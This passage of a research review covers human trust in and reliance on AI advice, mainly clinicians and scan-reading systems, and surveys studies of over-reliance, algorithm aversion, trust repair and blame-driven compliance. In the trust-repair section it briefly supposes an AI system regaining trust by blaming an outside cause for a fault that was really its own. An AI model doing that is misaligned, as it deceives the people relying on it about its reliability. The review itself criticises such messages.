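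Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered each one alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Another version, which they used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

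The researchers first studied 30 people with each version of the AI on the science questions and 20 doctors with the accurate version. They compared each trust rating with what the person did on the next problem, counting only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When people trusted the AI more, they switched to its answer more often, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups.

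The doctors rejected 68% of correct AI diagnoses when their trust was below 5 and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was 9 or 10 and 8% otherwise. H and F therefore both rose with trust, as they would if trust lowered the criterion. We can't tell from these figures whether sensitivity changed too, because the trust cutoff for correct diagnoses differs from the one for wrong diagnoses.

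Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI respond to each person's latest trust rating. When trust was low, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was high, it added a "counter-explanation" with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. They also tried delays that gave no new information.

| Change to the AI | Trust rating | Effect compared with no change, at that level of trust |
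|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation | Below 5 | Rejection of correct answers fell by 13–31%, and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| A 10-second message that the AI is thinking | Below 5 | No improvement in accuracy |
| A forced 10-second pause before the final answer | Above 8 | Inappropriate reliance fell and accuracy rose |

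The timing of the explanations mattered. When the researchers showed supporting explanations on every problem, the doctors' accuracy fell. On science questions with the accurate AI, constant supporting explanations made people with low trust reject more correct answers, perhaps because they had already seen many misleading explanations. Counter-explanations also lost much of their benefit when shown on every problem, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. Results were best when a single session used both types, with supporting explanations shown when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high.

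The pattern held with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. Without adaptation, people with low trust rejected 65.1% of its correct answers, and people with high trust accepted 56.4% of its wrong ones. With adaptation, these rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4%, and accuracy at these extremes of trust rose from 58.4% to 67.8%.

The main outcome, "total inappropriate reliance", is the share of correct answers that people reject (1 − H) plus the share of wrong answers that they accept (F). It therefore falls only when the gap between H and F widens. With the language model, it fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap roughly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

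The gap between the shares of correct and wrong signals people accept can widen without their getting better at telling the two apart. Someone with a d' of 1 and a criterion of 1 accepts 31% of correct signals and 7% of wrong ones, a gap of 24 points. If her criterion moves to 0, she accepts 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points, with the same sensitivity. The changes to the AI may have worked largely by making people's criteria less extreme. Many of the explanations were poor guides to whether an answer was right, because the researchers had GPT-4o write a convincing case for every option, including the wrong ones. A reader might still have noticed that some arguments were weak.

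The method depends on knowing how much a person trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from session records, using measures such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. Their best estimate correlated with people's own ratings at 0.51, and none of their estimates were good at identifying moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer immediately, while a clinician may wait months for a biopsy. Asking people to report their trust seems to have little effect on their behavior, because participants who never reported it behaved much the same.

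### Clinicians facing right and wrong advice

Studies of medical AI often leave out the data needed to calculate H and F. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that only 13 reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice. When a study reports only how often clinicians agreed with the AI, readers can't distinguish better judgment from a lower criterion. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

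Eleven of the studies in the review measured clinicians' attitudes before they used the system, such as trust in AI or confidence in their own ability. Two found that clinicians with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less often, and one of these also found that clinicians with higher trust in technology agreed more often. Another study found that attitudes made no difference. None of the eleven tested whether attitudes affected clinicians' performance.

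Explanations raised trust or similar attitudes in four studies, lowered them in three and made no difference in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the AI explained wrong advice. In three other studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", a standard close to appropriate reliance, rather than more trust.

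*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports both rates for 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictitious patients, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct.

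Participants accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (H of about 84%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (F of 50%), which gives a d' of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. They had some ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones but leaned towards accepting. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything. The rejections include 50 cases in which participants ran out of time. Excluding these raises both rates slightly, H to 87% and F to 52%.

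Participants also rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower for trust on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense that something was wrong, but they still accepted half of them. Choudhury and colleagues don't conclude that individual participants saw an error and accepted it anyway, because they can't tell that from an average. A participant might have had mild doubts about a plausible diagnosis she couldn't check.

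Clinicians don't always tend to accept advice from AI. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Küper and others, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than wrong advice but mostly relied on their own judgment. The dermatologists judged images in their own field, while the nurses judged general diagnoses and were recruited without a test of whether they could make such diagnoses alone.

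In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians enough evidence to discover that an AI was wrong. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels did not predict how well the drug worked.

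The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at an average of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still treated 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

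Vinas and colleagues expected the labels to influence physicians more if they thought the AI was reliable or had positive attitudes toward AI. They found no significant effect of either in the first experiment and dropped both measures from the second. The physicians may have followed the labels whatever they thought of the AI, because they had only the labels and the recoveries to go on. They may also have assumed that somebody had already tested the system.

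Following the labels also made the error harder to discover, because a physician who seldom treated the "low" patients had few chances to see the drug work on them. In both experiments, those who gave these patients more treatment rated it more effective for them. Similarly, a clinician who rejects most of a scan reader's flags without ordering a follow-up gets little evidence about which flags were right.

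### Expertise and trust in longer tasks

People who work with AI agents may accept or reject a whole piece of work that contains hundreds of small decisions. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a technology company use a coding agent and asked them to think aloud. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave their jobs.

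The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. When nobody intervened, the agent used other columns to make up a label for who had left, then predicted that label from the same columns, so the model's apparent accuracy of at least 90% was circular. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

People who started with more trust were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. Expertise seemed to matter more for understanding what the agent had done, since experts scored 51% on questions about their own model and novices scored 22%. The only two people who spotted or deliberately avoided the circular reasoning were expert data scientists.

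But expertise helped only those who stayed involved. The three of the eight experts who scored zero for understanding had left most of the work to the agent. In a later exercise without AI, most participants caught errors that were obvious from the text, but nobody caught one that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. An expert who doesn't look at the evidence can't use her knowledge to reject a wrong signal. The sample was 20 people from one company, so these results are possibilities for larger studies to test.

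### Does trust cause acceptance?

None of the studies of doctors, nurses and professionals described above randomly assigned people to high or low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason come closest to showing that trust leads to acceptance, because people rated their trust before they saw the next recommendation. But something else could have caused both the rating and the acceptance. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may trust the AI more and also give up her own answers more easily. If the AI has just been right three times, she may rate her trust higher and also copy its next answer. In the later experiments, the researchers varied the explanations, so the results support the claim that explanations affect people at a given level of trust.

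The very high correlations in that study also need care because they are based on averages. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with the groups' acceptance rates. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals and decisions, so a correlation of 0.9 between groups is compatible with a much weaker one between people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that people's trust in automation correlated only weakly, on average, with how much they depended on it. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

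The order of the questions creates another problem in the study of nurses and physicians. Participants accepted or rejected a recommendation and then rated their trust in it on the same screen. Someone who had just accepted it may have given a high rating to be consistent. The trust score also partly measured acceptance itself, because it averaged three answers, including how likely the person was to act on the recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues say they did not test whether trust causes acceptance.

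The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues rated the AI's reliability in a single question, after they had finished treating patients. The lack of a relationship could mean that trust had no influence, or that one late question was too crude to detect it. Among the 20 professionals, those with more expertise also tended to trust the AI more, so the effects of expertise and trust are hard to separate.

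*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a conversational AI's warmth and how far it adapted its advice to the user's situation. The experiment measured trust and other possible influences on reliance, and recorded whether people approved of an expert's view before and after the conversation. Trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted reliance, but the other kinds of trust measured did not. The analysis found no evidence that the AI's warmth or adaptation affected reliance through trust.

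People also accept signals for reasons unrelated to trust. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* called AI "terrible at math" but had no other help at two in the morning. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the designer who trusted AI least handed over much of the work because she didn't know how to do it herself. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it," she said. "But I need to." Defensive compliance also leads people to accept signals they don't trust. If such cases are common, acceptance can be high where trust is low, and raising trust would change little.

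A better test would change people's trust without changing the AI's signals. Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues did something similar, and clinicians accepted advice more often when told it came from another human. Since the label didn't change the advice itself, the extra acceptance must come from what clinicians believed about its source. They may have trusted a human colleague more, but they may also have found a colleague harder to contradict or expected one to share responsibility for a mistake.

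## Rejecting nearly everything: low trust after errors, and its repair

Trust in an AI partner can also fall, often after a person sees it make a mistake. Suppose the scan-reading system marks a spot as a possible tumour, the clinician orders a biopsy, and the spot turns out to be an old scar. She could conclude that the system confuses scars with tumours, or more broadly that it can't read scans. If she concludes that it can't read scans, she may stop looking closely at its flags, and she will then have few chances to learn that most are right.

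### How rejection sustains itself

The clinician learns whether a flag was correct mainly by following it up. If she accepts too many flags, she sees the system's mistakes in the biopsy results and can become more careful. If she rejects too many, she signs the scans off as normal and usually hears nothing more, so she gets little evidence that she should trust the system more.

Bad luck alone can start the loop. Suppose a large group of clinicians uses a system whose flags are right 80% of the time. Each clinician follows up every flag at first, but gives up on the system for good if wrong flags ever outnumber correct ones. A quarter of the group will eventually give up (the chance of a wrong flag divided by the chance of a correct one, or 0.2/0.8), most of them because the first flag was wrong. If they instead count each error as heavily as two successes, half will give up. The system is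 equally good for everyone, but those who gave up no longer collect evidence that could change their minds.

People seem to give errors more weight than successes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis for the claim that a robot's failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. The exact ratio warrants caution because the paper gives two different counts of the studies in that analysis.

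The loop can also begin without an error. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound, though participants never learned whether it was right. People who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly weighing it against their own judgment.

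A clinician who rejects nearly everything the AI suggests still gets some evidence of whether it was right. A tumour she dismissed may show up on a scan a year later, or a colleague may follow up a flag that she would have ignored. This evidence comes late, and a patient may be harmed in the meantime.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known experiments on people who abandon a machine after seeing it err predate today's language models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 people. They used "algorithm aversion" to mean the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical formula.

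In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the results of 15 predictions by the model, 15 of their own, both or neither. Everyone then chose once, for all of the next 10 students, whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

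The model was much more accurate than people were. Its predictions correlated with the students' results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

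The later studies changed the payments, the task and the human forecaster. In one task, people ranked US states by airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better in the practice round. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four studies that tested this.

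Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

Both findings can be true because people in the two sets of experiments had different information and different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were averse to the model after watching it make mistakes. Before that, their participants had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters, which fits the results of Logg and colleagues.

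People's reliance on an algorithm also depends on what they compare it with. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Similarly, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often against a stranger than against themselves, though this comparison is between separate studies. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Both lines of research would therefore lead us to expect resistance from a clinician who compares a flag with her own reading.

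Knowing an AI's overall record can affect people differently from watching its mistakes one by one. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed data from a study that had reported a general preference for human medical providers. People preferred the human when the two had equal records, but preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

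### Errors by language models

Recent experiments with language models show more reliance than rejection. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those five again. In the first of four experiments, the participants were 123 undergraduates and the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

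The advisor argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the advisor argued against the participant's original answer, whether it was right or wrong.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Adopted its answer, first conversation | Adopted its answer, fourth conversation | Adopted its answer, fifth conversation |
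|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The figures cover only conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant. Reliance fell as people saw errors, but an advisor that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded most of them in the fifth. Reliance probably rose from the fourth conversation to the fifth because the researchers used questions that people had answered confidently for the first four and one they were very unsure of for the fifth. The researchers estimate that people would have switched answers on the fifth question about 40% of the time by chance.

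Without feedback, people didn't learn to avoid the bad advisor. Across the experiments, a consistently wrong advisor persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback, and a consistently right one 38%. With feedback, the wrong advisor persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. An error can start the rejection loop only if the person finds out about it, and people often ask a language model about things they can't easily check.

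The fourth experiment compared language models with human advisors. People adopted the models' answers more often (83% against 65%), and the models also gained more from a good record. These results don't isolate trust in machines, because the models and humans made different arguments and the models' arguments may have been better.

These results don't refute algorithm aversion. Participants in the 2015 studies chose between the model and a human before seeing the forecasts that would count, so they could rely only on their general opinion of each. The students who talked to language models made a new decision each time, after hearing a new argument. Five conversations are also too few to show whether someone who uses a system for months will eventually stop listening to it.

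People can also be unforgiving of human advisors. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants were less willing to reuse advisors who had made errors. Whether or how an AI intervened made no significant difference to this reluctance.

### Blanket and discriminating skepticism

After the biopsy, a clinician with discriminating skepticism trusts the system less on scars, so she compares flagged spots with older images. She still takes a flag seriously when the older image is clear. A clinician with blanket skepticism distrusts the whole system because of the mistake and dismisses all its flags.

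Learning that an AI is often wrong doesn't teach a person to recognise its wrong answers. The students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues knew roughly how often their advisor had been wrong. But in the last conversation they adopted false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some clinicians describe a more selective approach. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians from intensive care and emergency departments at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. One emergency physician described their attitude as "trust, but verify" and wanted recommendations to make logical sense and be backed by robust data. A nurse who trusted AI "50%" still went through the reasoning and applied it to the patient.

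Both would need something to verify. Seven of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert with a full explanation and a link to the evidence, while two wanted a brief alert with a link. Ten preferred an alert that let them choose whether to review the recommendation. But the clinicians were responding to mock alerts and describing what they would do, and intending to check a recommendation may not be enough to catch a wrong one. In a test by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw.

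In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) propose that designers encourage doubt without causing people to reject useful systems. The article is a viewpoint by five visualization researchers, who are mainly worried about people trusting AI too much. They say they have seen clinicians unconditionally trust a model's predictions when its developers knew some were wrong.

Several of their reasons for doubt could help a clinician decide which flags to check. A model may fail on kinds of patients that were rare in its training data, so she might check flags on children's lungs more carefully if it was trained mostly on adults. Its performance may decline as patients or equipment change, which would justify extra checks after the hospital buys a new scanner. Other reasons are less useful here. If nobody can trace how the model reached its output, for example, that applies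 equally to its correct and incorrect flags.

Marai and colleagues also doubt that most users will explore elaborate explanations. They compare AI tools to spam filters, which hardly anyone tries to understand even after a failure. Whether clinicians question the right outputs may therefore depend on putting relevant evidence, such as last year's scan, where they will see it anyway.

### When rejecting everything makes sense

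Someone might defend blanket skepticism on the grounds that checking takes too long or that mistakes are too dangerous. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let p be the chance that a flag is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, L the harm of acting on a wrong one and k the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. If rejecting a flag counts as zero, the average values of the other policies are:

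- Accept without checking: pB − (1 − p)L
- Check, then accept only correct flags: pB − k

Rejecting everything is best only when pB is smaller than both k and (1 − p)L. Demanding checks alone don't justify it, because accepting flags unchecked may still do more good than harm. Nor do severe errors alone, because an easy check can prevent them. In the invented figures below, B is always 10.

| Chance a flag is correct | Harm of acting on a wrong flag | Cost of checking | Value of accepting all | Value of checking all | Best policy |
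|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Accept all |
| 80% | 100 | 5 | −12 | 3 | Check all |
| 80% | 100 | 9 | −12 | −1 | Reject all |
| 20% | 10 | 5 | −6 | −3 | Reject all |
| 20% | 10 | 1 | −6 | 1 | Check all |

Rejecting nearly all of a system's advice is easiest to defend when the system is usually wrong and takes a long time to check. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they found them too demanding to deal with. Stopping may have been reasonable if the checks took more time than the correct recommendations saved, though the experts among them may also have lost useful advice.

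Severity is a weaker argument for rejecting AI flags than it seems, because wrongly rejecting a flag can also do severe harm. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 75% of clinicians said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one. The researchers interpret the lower trust as a belief that critical cases need more human judgment, not as a blanket distrust of AI. Following a bad recommendation can do more harm when a patient is critically ill, but so can ignoring a good one. If the benefit of following good advice and the harm of following bad advice both double, the choice between accepting and rejecting stays the same, but checking the advice becomes more worthwhile.

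The defence also depends on a realistic value for p. A clinician who gave up on the system after an early run of errors may estimate p too low, and she won't discover this if she never checks. She could follow up one rejected flag in every 20, say, or ask the hospital to audit a random sample. Either would take much less work than checking every flag, and would show her if the system had been better than she thought or had improved since an update.

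### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Researchers have mostly borrowed trust repair methods from relationships between people. After a mistake, a robot can apologise, explain what went wrong, promise to do better or deny responsibility. These methods have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert tested all four in a 2023 experiment in which a robot made repeated mistakes. According to Kalluri's summary, none fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three trust violations.

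In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest that those mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover. They also describe earlier work in which an apology helped when people blamed a mistake on a lack of competence. In another experiment, people responded best when a robot blamed an outside cause for going off course and worst when it gave a reason that reflected on its integrity.

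That last result shows why restoring trust shouldn't be the only aim. A system could regain more trust by blaming poor image quality than by admitting a fault, even if the fault was the real cause. A promise can also mislead, because the scan reader will repeat its mistake unless someone changes the system. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, trust restored by such a message wouldn't be warranted, because the system's real capability didn't cause it.

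Webb and colleagues tested explanations for a refusal rather than an error. Their 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate, and some fires required both of them. Halfway through the game, the robot didn't come when the participant called because it was helping someone evacuate the building, out of the participant's sight. The robot told half the participants only "I'm busy" and explained to the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot returned after 30 seconds in both cases.

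| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation didn't prevent the initial drop in trust, but people who received it ended the game with significantly higher trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal at first and take the explanation into account later. The curt message was ruder as well as less informative, so its rudeness may have contributed to the difference.

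A longer trust questionnaire gives weaker support. Scores on it fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 points with it. Only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops are too similar to show that the explanation helped.

The game also prevented the rejection loop because participants needed the robot for some fires, so they kept working with it and saw it help again. Trust partly recovered even after the curt message. A clinician who can ignore a scan reader may never give it a chance to regain trust, however good its explanation is.

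### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that teams should aim for sufficient trust rather than as much trust as possible. The amount they need depends on the task and can change during a mission. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building but not enough to let it decide whether to keep searching or help a civilian.

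Besides repairing trust, the team can close such a gap by giving a human more control, which reduces the amount of trust the task requires. For example, the robot could refer the choice about the civilian to a firefighter. Webb and Hunt recommend lowering trust in a robot that is a poor match for the task. Their proposal is a framework, and they haven't yet shown that a team could measure and adjust trust this way during a real mission.

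A hospital could apply the idea by using a distrusted scan-reading system only to decide which scans a clinician reads first. She would still read every scan, so a wrong flag would do little harm, and she could keep comparing the system's flags with her own findings. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports a related remedy from further forecasting studies. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

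More trust doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork. In Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, the scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity, and an unreliable robot received the most trust while succeeding at only 33.4% of its tasks. Because these results follow from the simulation's rules, they show that trust and performance can diverge but not how often they do.

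### Disclosing weaknesses

An AI can help people judge its predictions by showing where it tends to fail. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000. Four of the five groups received predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers also trained a simple model on the AI's past mistakes and used it to show one group how accurate the AI was for similar individuals. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

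| Information people received | Average share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar individuals did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing the overall accuracy raised the odds of following a correct prediction by about 32%. It seemed to raise the odds of following a wrong one by a similar amount, but that increase wasn't statistically significant. Knowing the overall accuracy can reassure people who underrate the AI, but it doesn't help them identify which predictions to doubt.

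Information about individual predictions did help people choose when it was sound. Behzad and colleagues attached an appropriately low figure to half of the AI's wrong predictions and a misleadingly high one to the other half. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who saw either kind of case-by-case figure followed the AI's wrong predictions less when the figure was low and more when it was high. People had partly transferred their trust from the prediction to the figure, so disclosure helped only to the extent that the figures correctly flagged the wrong predictions. The experiment didn't begin with people who had already given up on an AI, so it can't show whether disclosure would restore their trust.

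### Withholding advice

An AI can also abstain, giving no recommendation in some cases. If it abstains when it is likely to be wrong, people see fewer errors and have fewer signals to check. Wolczynski and colleagues wanted to separate people's reaction to abstention from the benefit of better advice, so their AI abstained at random.

The analysis covered 455 people, each of whom made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

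| | Advice every time | Some abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between experts and non-experts, although the fall in acceptance among non-experts could be due to chance. "Experts" here means the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, not qualified advisers. Wolczynski and colleagues link the experts' greater acceptance to a lighter mental burden, because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views.

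Needless advice may also have irritated the group whose AI never abstained. When the other group's AI abstained, theirs recommended an alternative good option, sometimes to people who had already chosen a good one. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from needless advice rather than from abstention. Rejecting the final advice also wasn't always a mistake, since each problem had two good answers and a person might already have picked one. An exploratory analysis did suggest that abstention made the experts more accurate.

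A real scan reader would also need a distinct signal for abstention. Otherwise, a clinician who sees no mark on an image might assume the system found nothing and sign off a scan that it couldn't read.

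## Complying without trust to avoid blame

A clinician who doubts an AI that reads scans may still follow its flags to avoid blame. Whether this defensive compliance protects her depends on how likely the AI is to be right and how much blame each kind of mistake would bring.

### The blame threshold

Suppose she can only accept or reject the flag, and she expects no blame if her decision turns out to be right. Let q be the probability, in her judgment, that the AI is right. Let Bo be the blame for overriding a correct flag and Bc the blame for complying with a wrong one. The blame she should expect on average is:

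- Override: q × Bo
- Comply: (1 − q) × Bc

Complying brings less blame when (1 − q)Bc is smaller than qBo. Rearranging gives the condition:

q > Bc/(Bc + Bo)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 0.5, and she complies when she thinks the AI is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as wrong compliance, the threshold falls to 0.2. If she then thinks the AI is 70% likely to be wrong, q is 0.3, which is still above the threshold, so she complies. With Bc set at 1 and Bo at 4, she would expect 1.2 units of blame for overriding and 0.7 for complying.

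| Blame for a wrong override, compared with wrong compliance | Threshold | If she gives the AI a 30% chance of being right | If she gives it a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 0.2 | Complies | Complies |
| The same | 0.5 | Overrides | Complies |
| A quarter as much | 0.8 | Overrides | Overrides |

A hospital that doubled the penalty for both mistakes would not change the threshold, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the penalties. The chance that anyone discovers the mistake also matters. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, but patients rarely complain about a follow-up scan that found nothing. A record of the AI's flag makes a wrong override easier to prove, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images.

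Following a doubtful flag can also be good for the patient. The same formula applies to patient harm. If missing a tumour does four times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the clinician should follow a flag that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. Blame distorts her decision only when the ratio of blame for the two errors differs from the ratio of harms. For a frail patient, a needless biopsy might be as harmful as a missed tumour, so the threshold based on harm would be 0.5. If the blame threshold is still 0.2, she protects herself at the patient's expense when she follows a flag with q between 0.2 and 0.5.

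*Explainability matters* (2025) describes "defensive medicine" as departing from usual or good practice solely to reduce the risk of lawsuits and complaints. A doctor might, for example, order unnecessary tests or refuse to treat high-risk patients. The paper argues that opaque AI systems could make the problem worse by giving practitioners an incentive to comply with them whether or not they are accurate. One reason might be that a clinician who can't tell why the system flagged a finding has little to write down in defence of dismissing it.

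### Jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Some legal scholars expected the law to discourage doctors from following AI recommendations, because courts favour standard care and an AI might recommend something else. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on US adults in March 2020. Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard dose (4,500 mg), and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

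The researchers excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356 for the analysis. Each person read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physician who accepted the advice scored 5.77 and the one who rejected it scored 3.87. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.09 for accepting and 4.55 for rejecting. Rejecting the advice also changed the dose given, so these comparisons mix the effect of following the AI with the effect of giving the standard dose. For either dose, the physician scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, whatever the AI had recommended.

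Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was wrong in the versions where the physician accepted it and right in those where the physician rejected it. The ratings therefore correspond to Bc and Bo, and participants judged the physician more harshly for rejecting right advice than for accepting wrong advice. The ratio between Bc and Bo is still unknown because a reasonableness rating of 3.87 can't be converted into an amount of blame.

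In the replication *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used the same case to survey 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent.

| Group | Advantage of accepting a standard dose | Advantage of accepting a nonstandard dose |
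|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.90 | 0.54 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| German physicians | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| German adults | 0.51 | −0.14 |

The figures are differences between average ratings on the seven-point scale. All four groups rated the physician who rejected a standard dose significantly lower than the one who accepted it. In the replication, every group gave statistically equivalent ratings for accepting and rejecting a nonstandard dose, so rejecting unusual advice offered no clear protection.

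The advantage of accepting the standard dose was much smaller among US adults in 2023 than in 2020. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the wording of the question also differed slightly, and the replication excluded nearly half of its US participants. Both studies used one written case about one drug, without the opposing expert witnesses a real jury would hear.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

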